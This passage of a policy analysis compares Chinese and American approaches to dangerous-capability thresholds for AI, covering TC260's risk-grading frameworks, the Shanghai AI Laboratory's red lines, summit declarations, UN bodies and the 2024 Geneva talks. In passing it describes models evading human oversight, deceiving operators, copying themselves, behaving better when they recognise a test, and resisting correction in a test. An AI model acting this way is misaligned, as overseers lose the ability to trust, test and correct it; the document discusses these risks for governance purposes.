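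The voting rules are more precise than anything in the two earlier texts. The governing council can make a decision only if two-thirds of the members attend. It first tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 countries ratify, a meeting will need at least 26 members. If only 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes, fewer than half the membership, will be enough to carry a decision. In the 2023 Initiative, China had called for decisions by consensus.

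WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel. It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China responds that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

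### What the 2026 Shanghai conference added

Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference, which opened the day after the signing. He called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that it makes clear what he fears, because Chinese officials have used "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, as well as human command of a machine.

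Xi didn't suggest a threshold for triggering warnings, which an early warning system needs. He sharpened an earlier condition by asking countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. This objection could apply to any threshold that the US government sets alone and uses to decide what Chinese companies may buy.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the conference's closing document, goes further than the 2025 Action Plan in identifying what might be dangerous. The statement, which Jiemian published, mentions frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It urges leading companies to develop their models prudently and equip them with guardrails. It says AI agents need "clearly defined decision-making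 authority and behavioral boundaries", which is close to a role limit, but it doesn't list any decisions that agents may not take. It also restores the 2023 wording about AI always remaining under human control.

The concern about infrastructure overlaps with the American threshold of June 2026, which depends on a model's cyber capabilities. But the Chair's Statement includes no criteria for identifying a frontier model and sets no level of cyber capability at which a company should hold a model back. As a statement by the chair, it also carries less weight than a text that the participating governments have negotiated and signed.

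Chinese ministries released other plans at the conference. According to MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026), one on AI ethics proposes tiered governance, with different oversight for newer technologies such as agents and embodied AI (machines, such as robots, that act in the physical world). Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) adds that countries would act in light of their national conditions, which leaves each free to set its own tiers. Another plan, which the Shanghai Municipal Government summarised in *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), is largely about access to data, computing power and open-source models.

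### Room to negotiate or a way to avoid commitment

China could be keeping its language vague to leave room for negotiation. The open phrases in the Chinese texts would allow it to accept many different thresholds later without contradicting itself, while a government that publishes a number before talks begin must either defend it or be seen to retreat from it. The Initiative and the Action Plan also invite all countries to take part, so it would be unfair to fault them for lacking a figure simply because Biden's order had one. That order instructed American agencies and companies and needed no other country's consent.

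If this were the main purpose, however, later texts should have started to fill the gaps or at least proposed a way to do so, such as a working group, a deadline or a first capability to test. They have done neither, and China went from wanting to "carry out" tiered management in 2023 to wanting to "explore" it in 2025. The 2026 Chair's Statement still uses "explore", although frontier models became far more capable during those three years.

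China is specific about other matters. It names the UN bodies and standards organisations it supports. In his 2026 speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a weather-warning system. The WAICO agreement specifies quorums and majorities. Chinese standards writers have also worked on a domestic scheme for grading AI risk, so a lack of technical expertise does not explain the missing levels either. China is vaguest where a precise text would restrict Chinese developers, as the second reading predicts.

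A simpler explanation is that the subject used to matter less to Beijing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, argues that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) as a distant concern while their own models lagged behind. She thinks they take it more seriously now that those models are approaching the frontier, but leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Her account could explain the gaps in 2023 without assuming a negotiating tactic. It explains 2026 less well, because Xi himself warned of losing control of AI that year and the documents around his speech still contained no threshold.

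Judging by the three years of texts, China seems more likely to be avoiding a commitment on thresholds than leaving room to negotiate, though wording alone cannot prove a motive. American negotiators could learn more by asking their Chinese counterparts to name one capability that the testing system in Article 10 should cover.

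## How China grades AI risk at home

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official Chinese guidance on levels of AI danger. The standards committee TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Version 2.0 sorts AI risks into five levels but gives no test scores for assigning a system to a level. China also has binding rules that apply to some systems before release, but these depend mostly on what a system is for and whom it might influence, and much less on how capable it is.

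### Who issued the Framework and whom it binds

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work on version 2.0 of the Framework. Two bodies under the regulator, TC260 and CNCERT-CC (the national computer emergency response centre), released it. Research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, also took part. A powerful regulator therefore backs the Framework, but companies don't have to follow it. Sheehan and Singer compare its status to that of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary.

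They expect Chinese officials to turn the guidance into binding rules much faster than American officials would. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force, one of them mandatory.

The Framework is also better evidence than the diplomatic texts of how China would regulate its own companies. TC260 issued official English translations of both versions, but it released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

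### The unnumbered threshold in version 1.0

In version 1.0, TC260 (2024) came close to proposing a capability threshold. It recommended registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design to maintenance. TC260 did not give a number for the threshold or name a body to set one. It is also unclear whether "computing capacities" meant the operations used in training, as in the US executive order then in force, or the hardware on which a system runs.

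Version 1.0 also describes two of the dangers in Biden's order in almost the same terms. The first is help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction (TC260 adds missiles), and the second is automated cyberattacks. In late 2024 the two governments could have started a shared list of capabilities to test with these two dangers, though they would still have needed to agree on how much help to a non-expert was too much.

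### The five levels in version 2.0

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, recommended grading AI systems but did not explain how. Version 2.0 added three factors for grading them: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. The level of intelligence is the closest to a measure of capability, but officials weigh it together with the other two.

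SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists the levels in English in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the safe use of AI uses the same five Chinese terms. Translations vary, and the table shows this by including the terms that the business publication China Briefing uses for a draft national standard.

| Level | Chinese term | Framework 2.0, in SESEC's English | Draft standard, in China Briefing's English |
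|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 低 | Low | Low |
| 2 | 一般 | Moderate | General |
| 3 | 较大 | Considerable | Relatively serious |
| 4 | 重大 | Major | Major |
| 5 | 特别重大 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major |

The top four terms come from Chinese emergency management, where they can have exact meanings. Under the State Council's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents, an accident is in the highest class if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100 or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. The next class down starts at 10 deaths, and the one below that at three. The AI levels have no such figures. Grading AI is harder because the assessor has to predict harm instead of counting harm that has already happened. A regulator could still use the accident thresholds, for example by grading an application by the worst accident it could plausibly cause.

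TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the risk levels. Under its draft guide of January 2026, every organisation that builds, deploys or runs an AI application would have its safety capabilities assessed on a maturity scale, and its maturity level should be at least as high as the application's risk level. A hospital at maturity level 3 that wanted to run an application at risk level 4 would have to improve or let a more capable organisation run it. The guide doesn't ban applications at any level or require a government permit for them.

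On July 15, 2026, TC260 released the draft national standard for grading AI applications. Developers and operators would use it to grade their own applications by the probability and severity of each risk. According to China Briefing, the overall level follows the "highest and strictest" standard, so an application's most serious risk would set its level. Standards of this type are usually recommended, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company complies with binding laws. China Briefing expects that applications at the higher levels could later face filing, assessment or licensing duties.

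The standard may not be final for some time. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give September 13, 2027 as the deadline for comments, 14 months after the draft appeared. The year may be a mistake, because September 13, 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication, a common comment period for Chinese national standards.

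### Grading a chatbot and a power-grid agent

Two invented examples show how an assessor might apply the three factors and then the draft standard's test of probability and severity. In the first, an online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns.

1. **Scenario.** The chatbot works in retail, where people can get help in other ways if it fails. Its task is to generate text.
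2. **Level of intelligence.** It converses freely, but it can't issue refunds or change orders.
3. **Scale.** It serves 50,000 customers a month.
4. **Risks.** It will often give wrong answers about returns, at little cost to anyone. It might occasionally reveal a customer's address, which is less likely but more harmful.
5. **Grade.** The wrong answers suggest level 1 and the possible leak suggests level 2, so under the strictest-grade rule the chatbot is at level 2.

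The shop and its supplier would then need a maturity level of at least 2. They would also test whether the chatbot produces illegal, false or misleading content.

In the second example, the operator of a provincial power grid uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand.

1. **Scenario.** Hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks all depend on the grid. The agent's task is autonomous control.
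2. **Level of intelligence.** It plans several steps ahead and switches lines without asking a person first.
3. **Scale.** The grid serves 40 million people.
4. **Risks.** A wrong decision, or an attacker who takes over the agent, could black out the province. Both are unlikely, but people could die.
5. **Grade.** The agent belongs at level 4 or level 5. Which of the two it gets depends on the assessor.

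Under the January guide, the grid operator would test whether the agent's decisions can be explained and whether they hold up when someone interferes with its inputs. It would also look for backdoors. It would plan for staff to take over with one action, restore an earlier version or shut the agent down. The guide calls for rechecking the safety design after any marked change in the application's use, intelligence or scale. If the design no longer works, the operator has to return to the planning stage.

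The scheme doesn't specify how much human backup lowers a grade, so two assessors could both follow it and still grade the agent differently. One could choose level 4 because staff can take control within seconds. The other could choose level 5 because a cascade of failures can also spread within seconds.

The scheme also needs a way to weigh probability against severity. Suppose the chatbot causes 1,000 mistaken payments of 100 yuan each year, and the agent causes a blackout costing one billion yuan once in 10,000 years. Both have an expected loss of 100,000 yuan a year, but hardly anyone would give them the same grade. Severity must therefore count for more than it does when simply multiplied by probability. Without a published formula or table, two assessors could weight severity differently.

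The chatbot and the agent might run on the same language model. The chatbot could stay at level 2 even if its developer replaced that model with a far more capable one, as long as the chatbot's permissions and users didn't change. This is reasonable for judging the shop's chatbot, but it means the scheme can miss a dangerous model that has no application yet. A model that only a laboratory's own staff use would also count as small in scale.

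Newer standards may reduce some of this uncertainty for agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a report that proposes eight standards for agents, including one on classifying their applications. The report also covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but it mostly addresses near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use.

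### Registration and ethics review

China's main binding trigger for AI services concerns public opinion. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Providers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the Cyberspace Administration by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, and they added 48 services in March 2026. A shop's chatbot that discusses only parcels might not have to register, but a general chatbot open to the public would.

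These assessments have numerical pass marks. TC260's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI services call for at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The tests mainly cover content, such as political material, discrimination and illegal commercial conduct. They show that Chinese officials are willing to set numerical thresholds for what AI models say, though officials still grade more severe physical harm by judgement.

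China's rules on science and technology ethics come closer to capability. The Ministry of Science and Technology and other departments issued trial measures for ethics review that took effect in December 2023. An institution's own ethics committee reviews sensitive research first. For activities on a special list, outside experts must then examine the committee's decision again. Four of the seven entries concern biology and brain implants used in treatment. The other three cover the development of:

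- systems merging humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations involving risks to safety or health.

The grid agent would probably need expert re-examination under the last entry. Because the rule covers development, the review can take place before anyone connects the agent to a real grid. This entry is the nearest thing to a capability threshold in these binding rules, because it uses autonomy to determine which systems need expert review. But the list doesn't define "highly" autonomous, and the entry covers only systems meant for risky situations. A general-purpose model that could do the same job might not be covered until someone adapted it.

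The AI provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It adds no risk threshold. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, described the provision as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

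### The national emergency plan of 2025

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Overall Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. It mentions "AI security" once, in a list of things officials should monitor, next to unusual financial movements and network data security. AI doesn't appear in the plan's list of emergencies, which covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social security, so officials would have to classify an AI emergency by its effects. If an agent broke into a bank's systems, for example, they could treat it as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan counts as an accident and assigns to the Party's cyberspace office.

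A laboratory's loss of control over a model is harder to categorize if the model has not yet harmed anyone outside. If the model had broken into other systems, the laboratory could report a cybersecurity incident. If it had only resisted correction in a test, the laboratory would find little guidance in the list of emergencies on whether to report it.

The plan sorts most emergencies into four levels by social harm and scope, and leaves the exact criteria to the State Council and its departments. Two provisions could help with fast-moving AI emergencies. Officials must immediately report any event that might reach one of the two highest levels, even if it doesn't yet meet the criteria. They can also issue a warning when an accident becomes more likely and then, if necessary, suspend business or production. Chinese authorities have a way to stop dangerous activity early, but the plan doesn't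 specify any AI test result or other indicator for when to use it.

TC260 tried to fill in part of this system with a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, dated September 15, 2025 (China Law & Practice, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards*, 2025). The guide sorts and grades security incidents and sets out responses to them, but according to AI Safety in China, it doesn't explicitly address frontier risks.

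The paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that China adapt the safety policies of frontier AI companies, which test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan stricter measures for each tier of danger. The paper finds that these policies closely match the preventive stages of China's emergency system. The two would complement each other because the companies' policies have capability tests and thresholds, which the emergency plan lacks for AI, and the plan gives officials legal powers that a company's voluntary policy can't.

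### The search for a frontier line in 2026

China dropped a general AI law, which could have set a binding threshold, from its 2025 legislative agenda and chose to proceed through pilots, standards and narrower rules. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's priorities for 2026, published on April 4, include agent safety, grading AI applications, and assessing organisations' safety maturity. The priorities are mostly about applications and the organisations that run them.

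Official attention to frontier risks has nevertheless grown. In September 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Later that month, ahead of a meeting between Xi and Trump, it covered version 3.0 of TC260's Framework. If TC260 uses the Framework to recommend a threshold for frontier models, companies would not have to comply until a regulator adopted the threshold or a mandatory standard included it.

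### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The clearest Chinese capability thresholds come from outside the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It resembles the safety policies of American companies more than it does TC260's grading. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level, and a red line marks a danger that the developers should not tolerate. The two lines create three zones:

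- In the green zone, developers release a model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they strengthen safeguards and restrict how they deploy it.
- In the red zone, they suspend its development, its deployment or both.

Unlike TC260's five levels, the zones apply to the model itself, and developers test a model to decide which zone it belongs in. For a technical report accompanying the framework, the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found none beyond a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most had crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the testers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. Even with test scores, they had to judge how much a model's knowledge would help someone make a weapon.

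The laboratory's framework is not government policy, even though the state funds the laboratory. No regulator has to enforce its red lines, and American negotiators would be wrong to cite them as Chinese commitments. But the laboratory's ideas could enter official standards, because its director, Zhou Bowen, also takes part in TC260's work on AI. According to AI Safety in China, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring international mutual recognition of test results at the first meeting of a TC260 working group on March 31, 2026.

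The models have also changed since the laboratory's tests in 2025. Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks in July 2026. In August, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because Concordia isn't a regulator, its finding doesn't oblige any developer to hold a model back.

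## Severe-risk language in summit and UN texts

Between November 2023 and February 2026, four international summits on AI produced joint declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first and last declarations, neither of which contains a capability threshold. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which the United States signed but China did not, comes closest to setting one, because its signatories named dangerous capabilities and planned to work out thresholds together.

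| Text | United States | China | All endorsers | Most specific language on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight |
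| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Risks to the integrity of information |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "Potential security aspects" of AI |

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit at Bletchley Park in England opened two days after President Biden signed the order containing the American compute threshold. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which includes a list of the countries, the governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

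The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, the definition now covers many ordinary models. If it refers to whenever someone applies the definition, the threshold rises as more capable models are released, and a model with dangerous abilities can stop qualifying once better ones appear.

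The governments let each country set its own risk levels, suggesting that countries classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could therefore keep its risk grading, and the United States could keep its compute threshold.

On the second day, a smaller group agreed that it was important for governments and AI developers to work together on safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, including the United States, along with the EU and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not China. The list doesn't show whether China declined or was never asked, but the two governments already differed on testing six months before the Seoul summit.

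### The capabilities named in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which contains no threshold. Ministers from a wider group signed the more specific Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. In the Ministerial Statement, the signatories recognised that two kinds of capability could pose severe risks:

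- **Help with weapons.** A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them.
- **Evasion of human oversight.** A model could get around safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without explicit human approval.

Biden's order had named similar dangers, but it also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and automated cyberattacks. The omission of cyberattacks in Seoul matters more now than it did in 2024, because the American threshold of June 2026 depends on cyber capabilities alone. It covers neither of the dangers the United States singled out in Seoul.

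The ministers set out to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris, less than nine months later. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as joint work on thresholds, including thresholds for AI help in building biological and chemical weapons.

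In a hypothetical test, 5% of novices produce a workable plan for making a toxin without a model, and 8% do so with one. The model has raised their success rate by more than half, but 92% still fail. The ministers had not decided whether "meaningfully assist" referred to the relative increase, the final success rate or an expert's opinion of the plans, so two governments could run the same test and disagree about whether the model had meaningfully assisted the novices.

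The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" means that testers would judge the danger a model poses before its developer adds protections such as refusals. Biden's order took much the same approach. This is the safer method for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

On human oversight, the ministers considered both a model's capability, meaning what it can do when testers try to draw out an ability, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do in practice. For example, a model might be able to deceive its operators but rarely do so. Propensity is harder to turn into a threshold because it varies with the situation, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

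Under the Seoul text, each government would promote "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed in its own jurisdiction. The ministers didn't specify who would rule on a disputed result, or whether the findings would require a developer to delay a release or stop training.

### China's position and the missing proposals

The Ministerial Statement doesn't explain why China didn't sign it, so it is unclear which provision, if any, Beijing disliked. China probably did not object to treating AI help with weapons as a danger. Four months later, its standards committee included the danger of AI helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction in the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The ministers in Seoul also based their concern on three instruments that already bind both China and the United States: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological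 Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

China came closest to taking an official position on the Seoul commitments when it signed the Paris statement in February 2025. The signatories credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with strengthening cooperation on AI safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. By signing, China acknowledged the commitments but did not adopt them.

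The Paris text contains no proposal for thresholds, although ministers had set the Paris summit as the deadline for one. The Élysée's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), uses the word "risks" only once, about the integrity of information. Most of the statement concerns jobs, energy use, public-interest projects and access to AI, and a footnote limits it to civilian AI. The Washington research institute CSIS described the meeting in *France's AI Action Summit* as a marked shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI.

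The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported Vice-President JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. The Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill wrote that the United States gave no immediate reason for its decision. The declaration contained no frontier threshold, so the United States can't have been refusing one. The signatories reaffirmed their support for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Trump administration later opposed both, but this doesn't prove that the UN passage kept the United States from signing.

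A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, and took note of a voluntary, non-binding platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes the text and lists 89 countries and organisations as endorsers. India's public broadcaster had first counted 88, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave 91.

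Neither summit declaration after Seoul follows up on the plan for shared thresholds. The signatories may have continued some of the work elsewhere, but the joint commitment produced no agreed threshold.

### The two governments at the UN

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules, while the Trump administration opposes giving it that role. The disagreement was less visible in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU's representative welcomed the consensus on the text. The American delegation forced a vote that day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, but let the AI resolution pass without a vote.

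The Security Council debated AI on September 24, 2025, and the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) transcribes both governments' speeches. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, backed a central role for the UN and restated the 2023 Initiative's positions on human control and barriers to technology. He also called for preventing lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, and for an international response to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. He did not specify a capability level at which countries should act.

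Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI governance. He described "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress. But he also warned that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and have destabilising effects. He preferred "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and national sovereignty to bureaucratic management. He objected to international bodies with authority over governments, which does not rule out an agreement between two governments in which each applies the rules at home.

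By February 2026, the United States openly opposed the panel it had allowed the Assembly to create. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the American delegation requested a vote on the 40 proposed members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) as a "core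 issue".

The panel has no regulatory power. When it presented its first report in July 2026, its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The report does, however, contain measurements that could inform a threshold. According to Brookings' summary, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of that computing power, even if other UN members did not join.

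Both governments attended the first Global Dialogue that month in Geneva. The United States took part at working level, and White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, again backed the UN as the main channel. He defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Neither the US themes nor digital sovereignty requires a capability threshold.

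Other governments had similar priorities. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were unequal access, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. China can strongly support the UN process without facing much pressure there to say which capabilities are too dangerous.

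### Why signatures are weak evidence

The two governments have signed the same summit declaration only when it let each country set its own risk levels, as at Bletchley, or omitted severe risk, as in New Delhi. Four summits are too few to establish a rule, and the change of American president explains part of the pattern. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, while the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed the New Delhi text. No summit declaration signed by both governments would require either to restrict a model.

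Endorsing these declarations also requires very little. A signatory doesn't have to test a model or report a result, and nobody checks whether it has done anything. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios, while leading the American delegation in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States then appeared among the declaration's endorsers. This didn't really contradict his statement, because the measures in the declaration were voluntary.

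A new government may also not share the position its predecessor signed. In May 2024 the United States signed the Seoul statement, which recognised that a model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. In September 2025, under a new president, the US representative at the Security Council dismissed existential risk, a category that usually includes the loss of human control over AI. The Seoul statement has no withdrawal procedure, so the United States remains listed as a signatory whatever its current policy.

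Not signing a text is also an unreliable sign of disagreement. China did not sign the Seoul statement but later named one of the same dangers in its own guidance. The United States rejected the Paris text, which was weaker on severe risk than the Bletchley text, but set its own capability threshold 16 months later.

Declarations can still be useful to negotiators. In the Bletchley Declaration, both governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and an American or Chinese official could cite that statement if the other side denied there was anything to discuss. The Seoul wording on weapons and oversight could serve as a first draft for tests. But negotiators would need to see a government apply a particular threshold to its own companies, with a test and a duty to act on the result, to know whether it accepts that threshold.

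## The Geneva talks and the nuclear control statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. They published no shared definition of dangerous AI, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president. On November 16, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement limits the role AI may play, so it applies however capable AI becomes.

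### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks grew out of the two presidents' meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) described their conversation as candid and constructive, but also noted that Biden emphasized that the two countries were in competition. Six months later, on the eve of the Geneva meeting, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) announced that the two governments would discuss how each understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI.

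The agenda was closely related to thresholds. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reported that the officials would discuss how the two countries define "risk" and "safety". An American official told reporters not to expect a joint statement.

Two officials led the American delegation. Tarun Chhabra handled technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Commerce Department joined them. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout, Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist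 Party's foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) reported roughly nine officials on each side.

### The two readouts

The White House published the American readout as a second statement by Watson (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own readout on WeChat, and the Chinese government's website carried an English summary, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

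| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risk | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, and each side's measures to govern it |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
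| Further contact | Open lines of communication, to help manage competition | Carrying out what the two presidents agreed in California |

Only the American side reported raising misuse of AI, and only the Chinese side reported raising restrictions. The Associated Press story published by PBS, *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, opens with this contrast. Geopolitechs translates the Chinese complaint as "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN uses the harsher "restrictions and repression". China had already made essentially the same objection to technology barriers in its 2023 Initiative.

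The American complaint was partly about how the Chinese state uses AI, rather than what a model can do. The readout gave no examples, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. A capability threshold would do little about surveillance, since a government can track its citizens with face recognition software that is years behind the frontier.

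Both readouts mention risk, so the Chinese side did not refuse the topic outright. But neither government named a dangerous capability or reported how the other had defined "risk" or "safety", although the Americans had announced that comparing definitions was a purpose of the meeting.

### Why no second round followed

Four unnamed attendees cited in a Los Angeles Times story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), gave a bleaker account of the talks than either government's readout. They recalled that the Americans arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap".

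Reports from the time don't fully match these memories. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. An American official had also told reporters not to expect any particular result, which is hard to reconcile with the high hopes, although a delegation may hope for more than it announces. Both accounts could be true if the Chinese officials took nuclear accidents seriously but considered a general loss of control too remote to discuss.

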